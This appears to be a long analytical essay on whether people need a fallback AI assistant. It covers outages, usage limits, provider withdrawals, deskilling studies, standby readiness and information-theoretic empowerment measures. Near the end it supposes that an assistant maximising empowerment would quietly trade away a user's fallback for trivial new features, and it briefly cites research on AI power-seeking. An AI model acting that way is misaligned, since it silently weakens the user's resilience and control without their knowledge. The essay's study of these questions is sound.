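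A tighter usage limit is effectively a price rise, and it can cost a heavy user far more than outages do. At 99% availability, someone who works 40 hours a week loses A for an average of 24 minutes a week. A new limit of 30 hours a week would take A away for ten hours, and B would become worth $570 a week, yet the provider's status page would show no incident. Someone who uses A for five hours a week would not notice the limit, so it does most harm to the people who depend most on the assistant.

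The price of a given level of capability has meanwhile fallen sharply. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that using a model that matched GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a common test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Subscription plans can still become more expensive, because subscribers want the latest models and because an AI agent that works on code for hours uses many more tokens than a chat.

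Falling prices therefore don't directly protect someone who has built their work around a particular plan. They help indirectly, by improving the person's fallback. If cheaper models raise the value of an hour with B from $60 to $80, and B is still free, the most that A's provider can charge this person falls from $40 an hour to $20.

Providers often announce price changes in advance, which gives customers time to compare alternatives. A fallback for a price rise therefore doesn't have to be ready within minutes, but customers need to be able to move their work elsewhere before the new terms begin.

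### When a provider or a government ends access

In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a program for writing code. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice before Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity it bought directly for several Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude, and its customers could connect their own Anthropic accounts.

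Claude was working normally for almost everyone else, so Windsurf's customers could not have predicted their loss of access from an availability figure. Their contract was with Windsurf, but they lost access because of Windsurf's relations with two other companies. The second route to Claude helped them because the problem was a commercial decision about one buyer, and it would not have helped if Claude itself had failed.

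OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows that a person can lose a channel and receive a more capable one in its place. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, and the newer models did better on most tests. But GPT-5 was not a dominant channel for people who liked GPT-4o's manner or had adjusted their instructions to it, because it did not replace what they lost.

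In February 2026, President Trump similarly ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Some agencies, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase out the products. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued.

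An official who used Claude every day could have lost access to it even though the service was running and Anthropic wanted to keep selling it. An assistant from another company would have been a good fallback. A different program built on Claude might have helped with a fault in Anthropic's own app, but not with this loss of access.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns. The ban came suddenly and applied to one country, so economists could compare people who had lost ChatGPT with similar people who had not.

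*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and publishing code. It measured how output changed in Italy when the ban began and subtracted the change in the other two countries. This removes the influence of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

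The main measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Users who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing one on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days, the difference from the other countries was small and no longer statistically significant.

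The estimated fall of one half is imprecise. Releases are rare, and the standard error implies a fall of anywhere between about 10% and 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in these users' total activity or in broader measures of their output. They also found no effect on users who listed no organisation. The ban may have delayed the last step before publication more than it slowed programming in general, which would resemble Wu's results for trading programs.

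Italians quickly looked for ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose compared with the rest of the European Union, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers produced less because they spent time getting around the block. But their VPN and Tor data cover whole countries, so they cannot show whether the programmers who stopped publishing had turned to these tools.

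If the explanation is right, many Italians recovered by finding another route to ChatGPT, not by learning to work without it. In the dependency chain, they added a parallel part at the one link the ban had cut. A VPN doesn't help when the provider has closed a user's account or the service is down, so the quick recovery is weak evidence of how people would cope with those losses.

*Beyond Code* (2025) deals with the workarounds by looking only at the first week, before they had much time to spread. It estimates that the ban lowered the productivity of Italian users by 8.7%. This is an average over everyone, including people who kept their access. If a fraction *c* of users got around the ban and lost nothing, then

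measured effect = (1 − *c*) × effect on those who lost access.

If half of them had done so, the true loss for the rest would have been 17.4%. The 8.7% and the other study's 50% refer to different kinds of output over different periods, so they do not conflict.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that programmers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The Italian studies therefore measure the loss of one channel by people who still had others, including skills they had used every day until ChatGPT appeared four months earlier. Someone who now relies on an assistant for most of their work might lose much more, but would also have many more competing assistants to choose from.

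### If a provider runs out of money

An AI company could also withdraw its service because it was insolvent. A struggling company would probably raise prices and tighten limits first. If it failed anyway, a buyer might keep the service running, perhaps on worse terms, or shut it down and keep only the technology.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company gets into trouble, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank concludes that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to another.

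Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the biggest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

The Bank's warning suggests a common cause of failure that a list of outages would not show. Two assistants can run on separate equipment and still depend on the same investors, or on lenders' willingness to finance AI. If that willingness disappeared, A might become more expensive in the same month that B's provider closed. A program that already runs on the person's own laptop would be safer, because it needs no further funding. The Bank was assessing the financial system, however, and did not forecast that any particular AI provider would fail. The largest cloud companies also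 have other businesses to support them.

### Does competition make a fallback unnecessary?

A person might reasonably decide not to pay for B all year and to buy a replacement for A only if they need one. Wu's registry includes 17 companies that make and serve their own AI models, and most of them would accept a competitor's lost customer. If A's provider raised its price or closed the account, the person could subscribe to something nearly as good the same day.

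This argument is strong when applied to withdrawals. The earlier calculation assumed that replacing A took three months, which made B worth $570 a year as protection against a 2% risk of withdrawal. If competition shortens the search to one working week, B is needed for only 40 hours, and that value falls to 0.02 × 40 × $57, or about $46 a year. Competition also makes withdrawals and price rises less likely, because a provider that treats its customers badly will lose some of them.

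Competition helps much less with outages. Half of ChatGPT's incidents in the data from Chu and colleagues ended within 79 minutes, so someone who starts comparing alternatives when the service stops may finish about when it returns. Competition therefore hardly changes the $1,140 that B is worth because of outages. Rivals can also fail together, as the Cloudflare outage showed, and a lending crisis could hit several of them at once.

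The one-week estimate also assumes that the person can move their work to another provider. This is hard when an assistant holds years of drafts, instructions and connections to other programs, though easy for someone who asks it unrelated questions. After losing his chat history, Bucher could have opened an account with another provider within minutes, but it would not have contained his two years of work.

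## Whether a fallback works when it is needed

A second subscription would not have helped Bucher much if all his drafts and course plans had been in ChatGPT, because he would have had nothing to use it on. In the running example, B is worth $4,993 a year only if the person can start using it at once whenever A is down and B is working.

Let σ be the probability that the person succeeds in switching to B when A is down and B is running. B's yearly value before costs is then *H*(1 − *a*)*b*σ*v*. If σ drops from 1 to one-half, this value falls from about $4,993 to about $2,497, and the time with no usable channel rises about tenfold, from 4.4 to 46 hours a year. B's availability is still 95%, so its provider's status page does not show the problem.

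### Hot, warm and cold standby

Engineers classify backups by how ready they are. A hot standby runs all the time with current data and can take over almost immediately. A warm standby needs a few more steps before it can take over. A cold standby is switched off or not yet set up. For example, a person's backup tool would be hot if it were already open with the same files, warm if the person had an account but still had to upload the files, and cold if the person had only decided which tool to sign up for.

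How much the delay matters depends on how long A's outages last. The 87.6 hours of downtime could be 67 outages of 78 minutes each or one long outage.

| Standby | Time to switch | B's yearly value, 78-minute outages | B's yearly value, one long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | None | $4,993 | $4,993 |
| Warm | 10 minutes | $4,353 | $4,984 |
| Cold | 2 hours | $0 | $4,879 |

A cold standby is useless in a short outage but almost as good as a hot standby in a long one. It may therefore be enough for someone who mainly fears that the provider of their primary channel will close their account.

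A hot standby takes more money and work, because the person has to pay for B and keep its files current all year. If B mirrors A's files instantly, a deletion in A, like the one Bucher suffered, also deletes the copy in B. An older copy without automatic updates protects against this.

### What has to be ready

Readiness has five parts, and each can fail while B itself is running normally.

| Part | Example of a failure |
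|---|---|
| Access | The login code for B goes to an e-mail account that the person can no longer open |
| Current data | B has last year's version of the course plan |
| Skill | The person has forgotten how to do the parts of the job that B cannot do |
| Capacity | B's free plan allows ten requests a day, and the job needs fifty |
| Time to switch | Moving the work takes until Friday, and the deadline is Thursday |

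The person needs all five parts, so they are in series. If each is in order 87% of the time, independently of the others, all five are in order only 50% of the time. Perfecting one part raises this to 57%. In practice, the parts probably tend to fail together, because someone who forgets to update the files is also likely to forget the password, so the overall chance is somewhat better than 50%.

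A person can check access and data in a few minutes. It is harder to tell whether a skill has survived months without use.

### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with the autopilot and related aids all switched off.

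The pilots' ability to read the instruments and work the controls was mostly intact. During arrival, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds without flight aids and 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio-navigation equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does.

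The researchers also secretly disabled some warnings and gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much of the weakness was due to automation. But its results resemble those of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their command of procedures. Taking over a half-finished project from an AI assistant is more like navigating than steering, because the person first has to work out what the assistant has done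 and what remains.

### Colonoscopists with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who kept working without AI on some days. Four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on.

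The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the program arrived with 648 done without the program in the three months afterwards. The same 19 experienced doctors carried out both sets. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

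The total number of examinations also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and freed appointments for other patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the heavier workload may have lowered detection. Osmani also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

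With the program on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also less than before they had it. Both figures could have fallen because the workload or the patients changed, or because the doctors became less vigilant and the program only partly made up for it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats the objection that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell by a fifth and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which is harder to reconcile with a serious loss of skill, although the doctors found few of these in either period.

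A newer trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar program. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the program | After |
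|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last stages. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between those stages, which could have hidden a loss in their group. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but practice could have hidden a loss there too.

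The Polish doctors still used the program on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once the program is gone. Someone whose assistant is down for a morning is much like the Polish doctors, while someone whose provider has withdrawn it is more like the Norwegians and may do badly at first, then recover.

### Skill in office work

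Experiments with language models have also found losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with AI help at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, the people who had been helped solved 76% and the others solved 89%. The helped group also skipped more problems, so reduced effort may explain the gap better than forgetting.

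How people use an assistant seems to matter. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), AI users who got feedback meant to make them think about how they used the assistant later scored close to people who had worked without AI.

Some users never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those without one averaged 67%. Someone who never acquired the skill, like the South Korean undergraduate who had only ever coded with ChatGPT, needs to learn it before they can keep it in practice.

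People can also misjudge how well they would do alone. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), predictions based on participants' performance with AI overestimated their later unaided performance by 0.22 correct answers a minute, or about 6%. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the result does not show that AI made them worse. But it is a reason for people not to judge their own skill by work done with an assistant.

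An organisation can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a company that stopped using a program that automated part of its accounting. According to Scientific American, the accountants had used it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The loss became obvious only when the program was gone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) warns that workers and managers may not notice such a loss while the automation is running.

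### When A's users all arrive at once

A skilled person with a working account can still fail to reach B if too many other people are trying. Suppose B's provider normally serves one million people at a time and has room for 1.5 million, while A's provider serves ten million. If A stops and a fifth of its users turn to B, three million people compete for 1.5 million places. Only half get through, so σ is one-half even for someone who has prepared everything else.

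In general, if demand exceeds B's capacity *K*, the share of people it can serve is

*K*/(*N*ᵦ + *sN*ₐ),

where *N*ᵦ and *N*ₐ are the usual numbers of users of B and A, and *s* is the share of A's users who switch. Because A is so much larger in this example, 5% of its users are enough to fill all of B's spare room. The result may be worse than the formula suggests, since people who get an error message tend to try again and add to the load.

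B's average availability is a poor measure of this risk, because most of the record comes from days when A was working. Individuals usually cannot reserve capacity as companies can, but they can choose a less popular fallback or one that runs on their own computer.

### Open-weight models as fallbacks

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no other users to compete with, and the model's maker cannot switch it off remotely.

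Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

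Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, uses the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a gap of 4.4 months. The gap varies by subject, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one in cybersecurity.

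These models are far too large for a laptop. A model with *P* parameters (the numbers it learns in training), each stored in *q* bits, takes *Pq*/8 bytes. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, gives the size of the earlier Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, that is 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. A company with suitable servers could have a fallback only about three months behind the best assistants, but an individual would have to use a much smaller and weaker model. The smaller model may be good enough, since B needs to cover only eight outcomes.

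An individual can also rent a large open-weight model from a hosting company, but a cloud failure or a rush of new users can make it unavailable.

If running a model at home requires $2,000 of extra hardware that lasts four years, it costs $500 a year. That is reasonable for someone who works 2,000 hours and gains $1,140 a year from B, but not for the light user who gains $114. The owner also has to keep the surrounding software working and secure. The model does not improve, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release. But an old copy still does everything it did when it was new, which is what matters most in a fallback.

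Governments can still restrict the use of a model that nobody can switch off. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

### What European law asks of financial firms

EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* summarises the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses. The Act's full text, also on EUR-Lex, requires these firms to look for single points of failure and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. For all but the smallest firms, the tests must include switching from main systems to backups.

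Firms also need an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, so that they can leave the provider without disrupting their business. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm will move its data to another provider or back in-house, and the firm must test it. Regulators' detailed standards for continuity tests must account for a provider's possible insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in its country. A firm that relied on one AI company for an important function would therefore have to consider the end of that service as well as outages.

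Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider concentration risk, including whether it could easily replace the provider and whether it already buys other important services from the same company or a closely connected one. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several providers. These rules do not require a second provider, so a firm may decide that depending on one is worth the risk.

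The Act is stricter with central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns shares and bonds. They must have a second site far enough from the main one that the same event is unlikely to affect both, and staff must be able to reach it immediately. The second site may offer a lower level of service as long as critical operations can continue.

These rules show what legislators think readiness requires, but they are not evidence that firms following them recover faster. A firm can have a written exit plan that would not work when needed. The yearly switch to backup systems is a better check because an expired password or a missing file will stop the switch and reveal the problem.

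### How often to practise

A person can run a small drill by doing an hour of ordinary work with B instead of A, which costs $40 in lost output. Whether the drill is worth the money depends on how often B develops an unnoticed fault and how soon the person would find the fault without the drill.

Suppose that such a hidden fault and an outage of A lasting 20 working hours each occur at random, once a year on average, and that the person cannot repair B until the outage is over. The most recent event before an outage is then equally likely to be a fault or an earlier outage, after which the person made sure B worked. Without drills, B is therefore usable in half of all outages. The table shows how this changes if the person also holds evenly spaced drills, finding and repairing any fault each time.

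| Drills a year | Chance that B is ready when A fails | B's yearly value after the cost of drills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $570 |
| 1 | 72% | $776 |
| 2 | 82% | $850 |
| 4 | 89% | $859 |
| 12 | 96% | $615 |

Two to four drills a year are best here. Monthly drills make B more dependable, but the burden of running them leaves the person only slightly better off than with no drills.

If the same 20 hours of downtime were spread over about 15 short outages, most tests of B would come from the outages themselves. B would be ready for 94% of them without any drills, and perfect readiness would add only $71 a year. Drills are therefore most useful when A rarely fails, but that is also when people are most likely to neglect them, as Ericsson did in years with few disruptions.

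The calculation treats readiness as either present or absent, but skills fade gradually and at different rates. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice skills such as navigation and diagnosing faults more often than handling the controls. They also suggest that pilots could keep these skills by closely following what the automation does, though they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

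In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and record performance with and without it separately. A lecturer could do the same by preparing one class each term without the assistant and noting how long it takes. The kind of class should change each time, because the pilots' practice with puzzling readings did not help them with unfamiliar ones.

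## Whether empowerment measures notice the loss of a fallback

Several research groups want AI assistants to increase people's control over their surroundings, and many of them measure that control by empowerment. An assistant trained to increase empowerment has a reason to protect someone's fallback only if losing it lowers the measure. For A and B, that depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the person learns that A is down before or after choosing what to do.

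### Control measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even when they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment quantifies this preparedness without reference to what the person wants.

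The number comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty as entropy:

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from 1,024 equally likely outcomes has 10 bits. Let *X* be a person's action and *S* the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information between them is

*I*(*X*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*X*),

where *H*(*S*|*X*) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Suppose a person flips a coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. If the switch always works, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of what the person chose 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. If the lamp ignores the switch, it is zero.

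Mutual information also depends on the person's habits. Someone who always leaves the lamp on has a mutual information of zero, however good the switch is. Empowerment removes the influence of habit by taking the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce:

*E* = max *I*(*X*; *S*), over all distributions *p*(*x*).

Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, because it is the most information that a noisy line can carry reliably. The distribution that achieves it is used only in the calculation, and people don't have to act according to it. Empowerment therefore describes what a person could bring about, whatever they actually do.

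If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. There are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but they lead to at most 61 squares, and a square counts only once however many routes lead to it, so the agent's empowerment over five moves is at most 5.9 bits.

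### Three calculations for A and B

In the running example, an action is a request to one channel for one outcome. The person has to make one request, chosen from 1,024 possible requests to A and eight to B.

Suppose first that neither channel ever fails. B's eight outcomes are all among A's 1,024, so the person can reach 1,024 states with or without B, and empowerment is 10 bits either way. This calculation restates the short argument against B mathematically, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes that A never fails.

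Now suppose the channels can fail, and the person must choose a request before finding out whether A is up. Every failed request leads to the same state, in which nothing has happened. Without B, the resulting state identifies the request 99% of the time and carries no information about it otherwise, so empowerment is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 bits.

Adding B's requests does not raise this figure. To prove it, let *q* be the distribution of states that results when the person spreads requests evenly over A's 1,024 outcomes. Each outcome then has probability 0.99/1,024, and failure has probability 0.01. The divergence of a request *x* from *q* is

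*D*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*s*|*x*) log₂[*p*(*s*|*x*)/*q*(*s*)],

which measures how much the results of that request differ from *q*. However the person chooses among requests, the mutual information cannot exceed the average divergence of the requests they make. If no request has a divergence above 9.9 bits, no way of choosing can therefore yield more than 9.9 bits.

For a request to A, the divergence is

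0.99 log₂ 1,024 + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.01) = 9.9 bits.

For a request to B, it is

0.95 log₂[0.95/(0.99/1,024)] + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.01) ≈ 9.56 bits.

Every request to B would lower the average, so the best distribution never uses B, and empowerment stays at 9.9 bits. This makes sense for someone who has to commit in advance, because B offers nothing that A does not and fails more often.

The proof assumes that all failures look the same. If A and B displayed different error messages, each message would count as a separate state, and B would add about 0.0001 bits. But that gain would come from B's distinct error message rather than its value as a fallback.

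Finally, suppose the person can see whether A is working before choosing. Empowerment is 10 bits when A is up. When A is down, B offers eight outcomes, or 3 bits, and works 95% of the time, which gives 2.85 bits. The average is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2.85 = 9.9285 bits.

Without B, the person has no control when A is down, and the average is 9.9 bits. B is therefore worth 0.0285 bits.

| Assumption | A alone | A and B |
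|---|---|---|
| Neither channel ever fails | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Channels fail, and the person chooses before knowing whether A works | 9.9 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Channels fail, and the person sees whether A works before choosing | 9.9 bits | 9.9285 bits |

If the person could also choose to do nothing, B's worth would rise only slightly in the last row, to 0.029 bits, and would still be zero in the other two rows.

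The last two rows use the same channels and failure rates but differ in what the person knows, so by this measure B's whole value depends on knowing when to use it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) draws the general distinction between empowerment calculated from one blended set of probabilities and empowerment calculated separately for each state and then averaged. Salge and colleagues report that the blended figure can never exceed the averaged one.

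People often discover an outage only when a request fails, so a calculation that covers several steps must let later actions depend on earlier results. Klyubin's definition does not allow this, because the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. As Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Philippe Capdepuy later extended the definition to agents that react to what they observe. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most situations. Feedback does give a fallback some value where it would otherwise have none, though only 0.0285 bits.

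### Twenty-one extra outcomes

B raises the person's empowerment by only 0.29%, mainly because A rarely fails. B also adds only 0.58% to the average dollar value of an hour, but that amounts to $4,993 a year. The logarithm makes B's contribution larger relative to A's. During an outage, B provides 3 bits compared with A's usual 10, although it reaches fewer than 1% of A's outcomes.

The trouble starts when an assistant has to trade B against something else. Suppose a developer could improve A so that it reaches 1,045 outcomes instead of 1,024, but the change would make B unusable, perhaps because A would no longer save files in a format that B can open. The person's empowerment would be

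0.99 × log₂ 1,045 ≈ 9.9290 bits,

slightly more than the 9.9285 bits that A and B provide together. An assistant that maximised empowerment would make the change. It would do so even if the 21 new outcomes were fonts that the person would never use.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this kind of mistake has no upper limit. In one of its examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One setting of the assistant lets the person reach any of the goals. Another blocks all four but lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to the goals. The second setting gives the person 9 bits of empowerment, while the first gives only 3.7. Adding more switches or more steps widens the gap without limit.

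Their example is artificial, and an assistant that left people unable to do anything they wanted would soon lose its users. Losing B is harder to spot, because the person gets a slightly better A and notices nothing wrong until the next outage.

### What empowerment-based assistants maximise

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were among the first to test empowerment as a goal for an assistant with real users. They also simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid, with a helper that could move the blocks. When the person was in the centre and the helper tried to infer the destination from two wrong candidates, the person reached the destination in 55% of trials. With a helper that maximised the person's empowerment, the person always reached it but took more steps. The approach is appealing because the helper doesn't have to guess the person's goal, so it can't act on a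 wrong guess.

To estimate empowerment on the grid, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences of actions and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. For a harder task, in which people landed a simulated spacecraft, they used the variance of the end states as a quick substitute. Counting end states would assign no value to B, because B's outcomes would already be counted and the simulated person could not react to a failure halfway through. With enough simulated sequences, the possibility of failure would even raise the count by one, because "nothing happened" is also an end state.

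*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for more complicated settings. They replaced the maximum in the definition with what the person actually does, and called the result effective empowerment. At each step, it measures the mutual information between the person's current action and a state at a random later time. The assistant maximises the sum of these amounts, with later steps counting for less. In the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook in a cramped kitchen scored 91 points with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method.

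Effective empowerment handles the 21 extra outcomes well, because new features that the person never requests add nothing to it. If the person asks A only for the eight common outcomes, equally often, effective empowerment for a single hour is 2.97 bits without B. If the person switches to B during outages and uses it in the same way, B again adds 0.0285 bits, which is now about 1% of the total.

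But B counts only if the person already switches to it. If they wait for A to come back, B adds nothing to the measure. B also adds nothing if they always ask it for the same thing, since a completely predictable action carries no information. This is a serious gap, because a person may keep B mainly for an event that has not happened yet, such as the closing of an account.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies effective empowerment to AI agents themselves, as an indicator of how capable they are. The paper averages it over the states an agent encounters but also defines it for a single state. The single-state version would suit fallbacks better. An evaluator who looked only at hours when A was down would find 2.85 bits with B and none without it, provided the person made varied use of B.

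*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its premise is that routine code is easy to predict, so a programmer who types it has little influence over what comes next. The method cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. It then trains the assistant to supply that much and stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. In a study with 18 participants, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one without this training that was limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's.

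The study supports the method as a way to make an assistant less intrusive. It has no bearing on fallbacks, because the only state in the mathematical model is the text of the program. The model leaves out outages, other tools, and the programmer's own ability to work unaided, which is also a fallback. Typing routine code may help programmers keep that ability, but the method treats it only as work for the assistant to take over.

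Most of these methods also consider only one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a bystander into simulated grids where an assistant was helping someone else. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, and the result depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. Fallbacks with limited capacity could create the same conflict, because an assistant that reserved places on B for its own user would leave fewer for everyone else.

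### Learning from records with few outages

An assistant that estimates empowerment from experience can learn B's value only from hours when A was down. If A's 87.6 hours of yearly downtime come in one outage, a record of 1,000 consecutive hours that starts while A is working has an 89% chance of containing no outage. An estimator trained on that record would have no evidence that A can fail, so B would appear to add nothing.

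A longer record helps only slowly. Suppose a developer can measure the person's control perfectly each hour, and compares hours with B to hours without it. The hourly figure is almost always 10 bits, with occasional drops to 3 or zero. These drops make the average so noisy that a difference of 0.0285 bits would reach twice its standard error only after about 7,400 hours, or ten months, of each arrangement. This assumes that the hours are independent. Real outages often last several hours, so the developer would need more data.

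The benchmarks make this problem worse because, in the experiments by Myers and colleagues, the assistant collects its training data while working alongside the simulated person. The data therefore include no periods when the assistant is absent.

Developers could solve much of this problem by deliberately switching the assistant off during training. Twenty hours of simulated outage would be enough to show that the person has several bits of control with B and none without it. Developers would then multiply that difference by the true share of time that A is down, which is much easier to estimate for outages than for withdrawals.

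### Counting goals instead of states

Some researchers prefer to measure power by what an agent could achieve across many possible goals. The best-known measure of this kind is POWER, from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used it to study whether AI systems would seek power for themselves, but the formula can equally describe a person. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives its main ingredient:

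average optimal value = 𝔼[*V*\*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most that an agent in state *s* could expect to obtain for a given goal, with later rewards discounted, and the average runs over goals drawn at random. POWER rescales this average and leaves out the reward for the present state.

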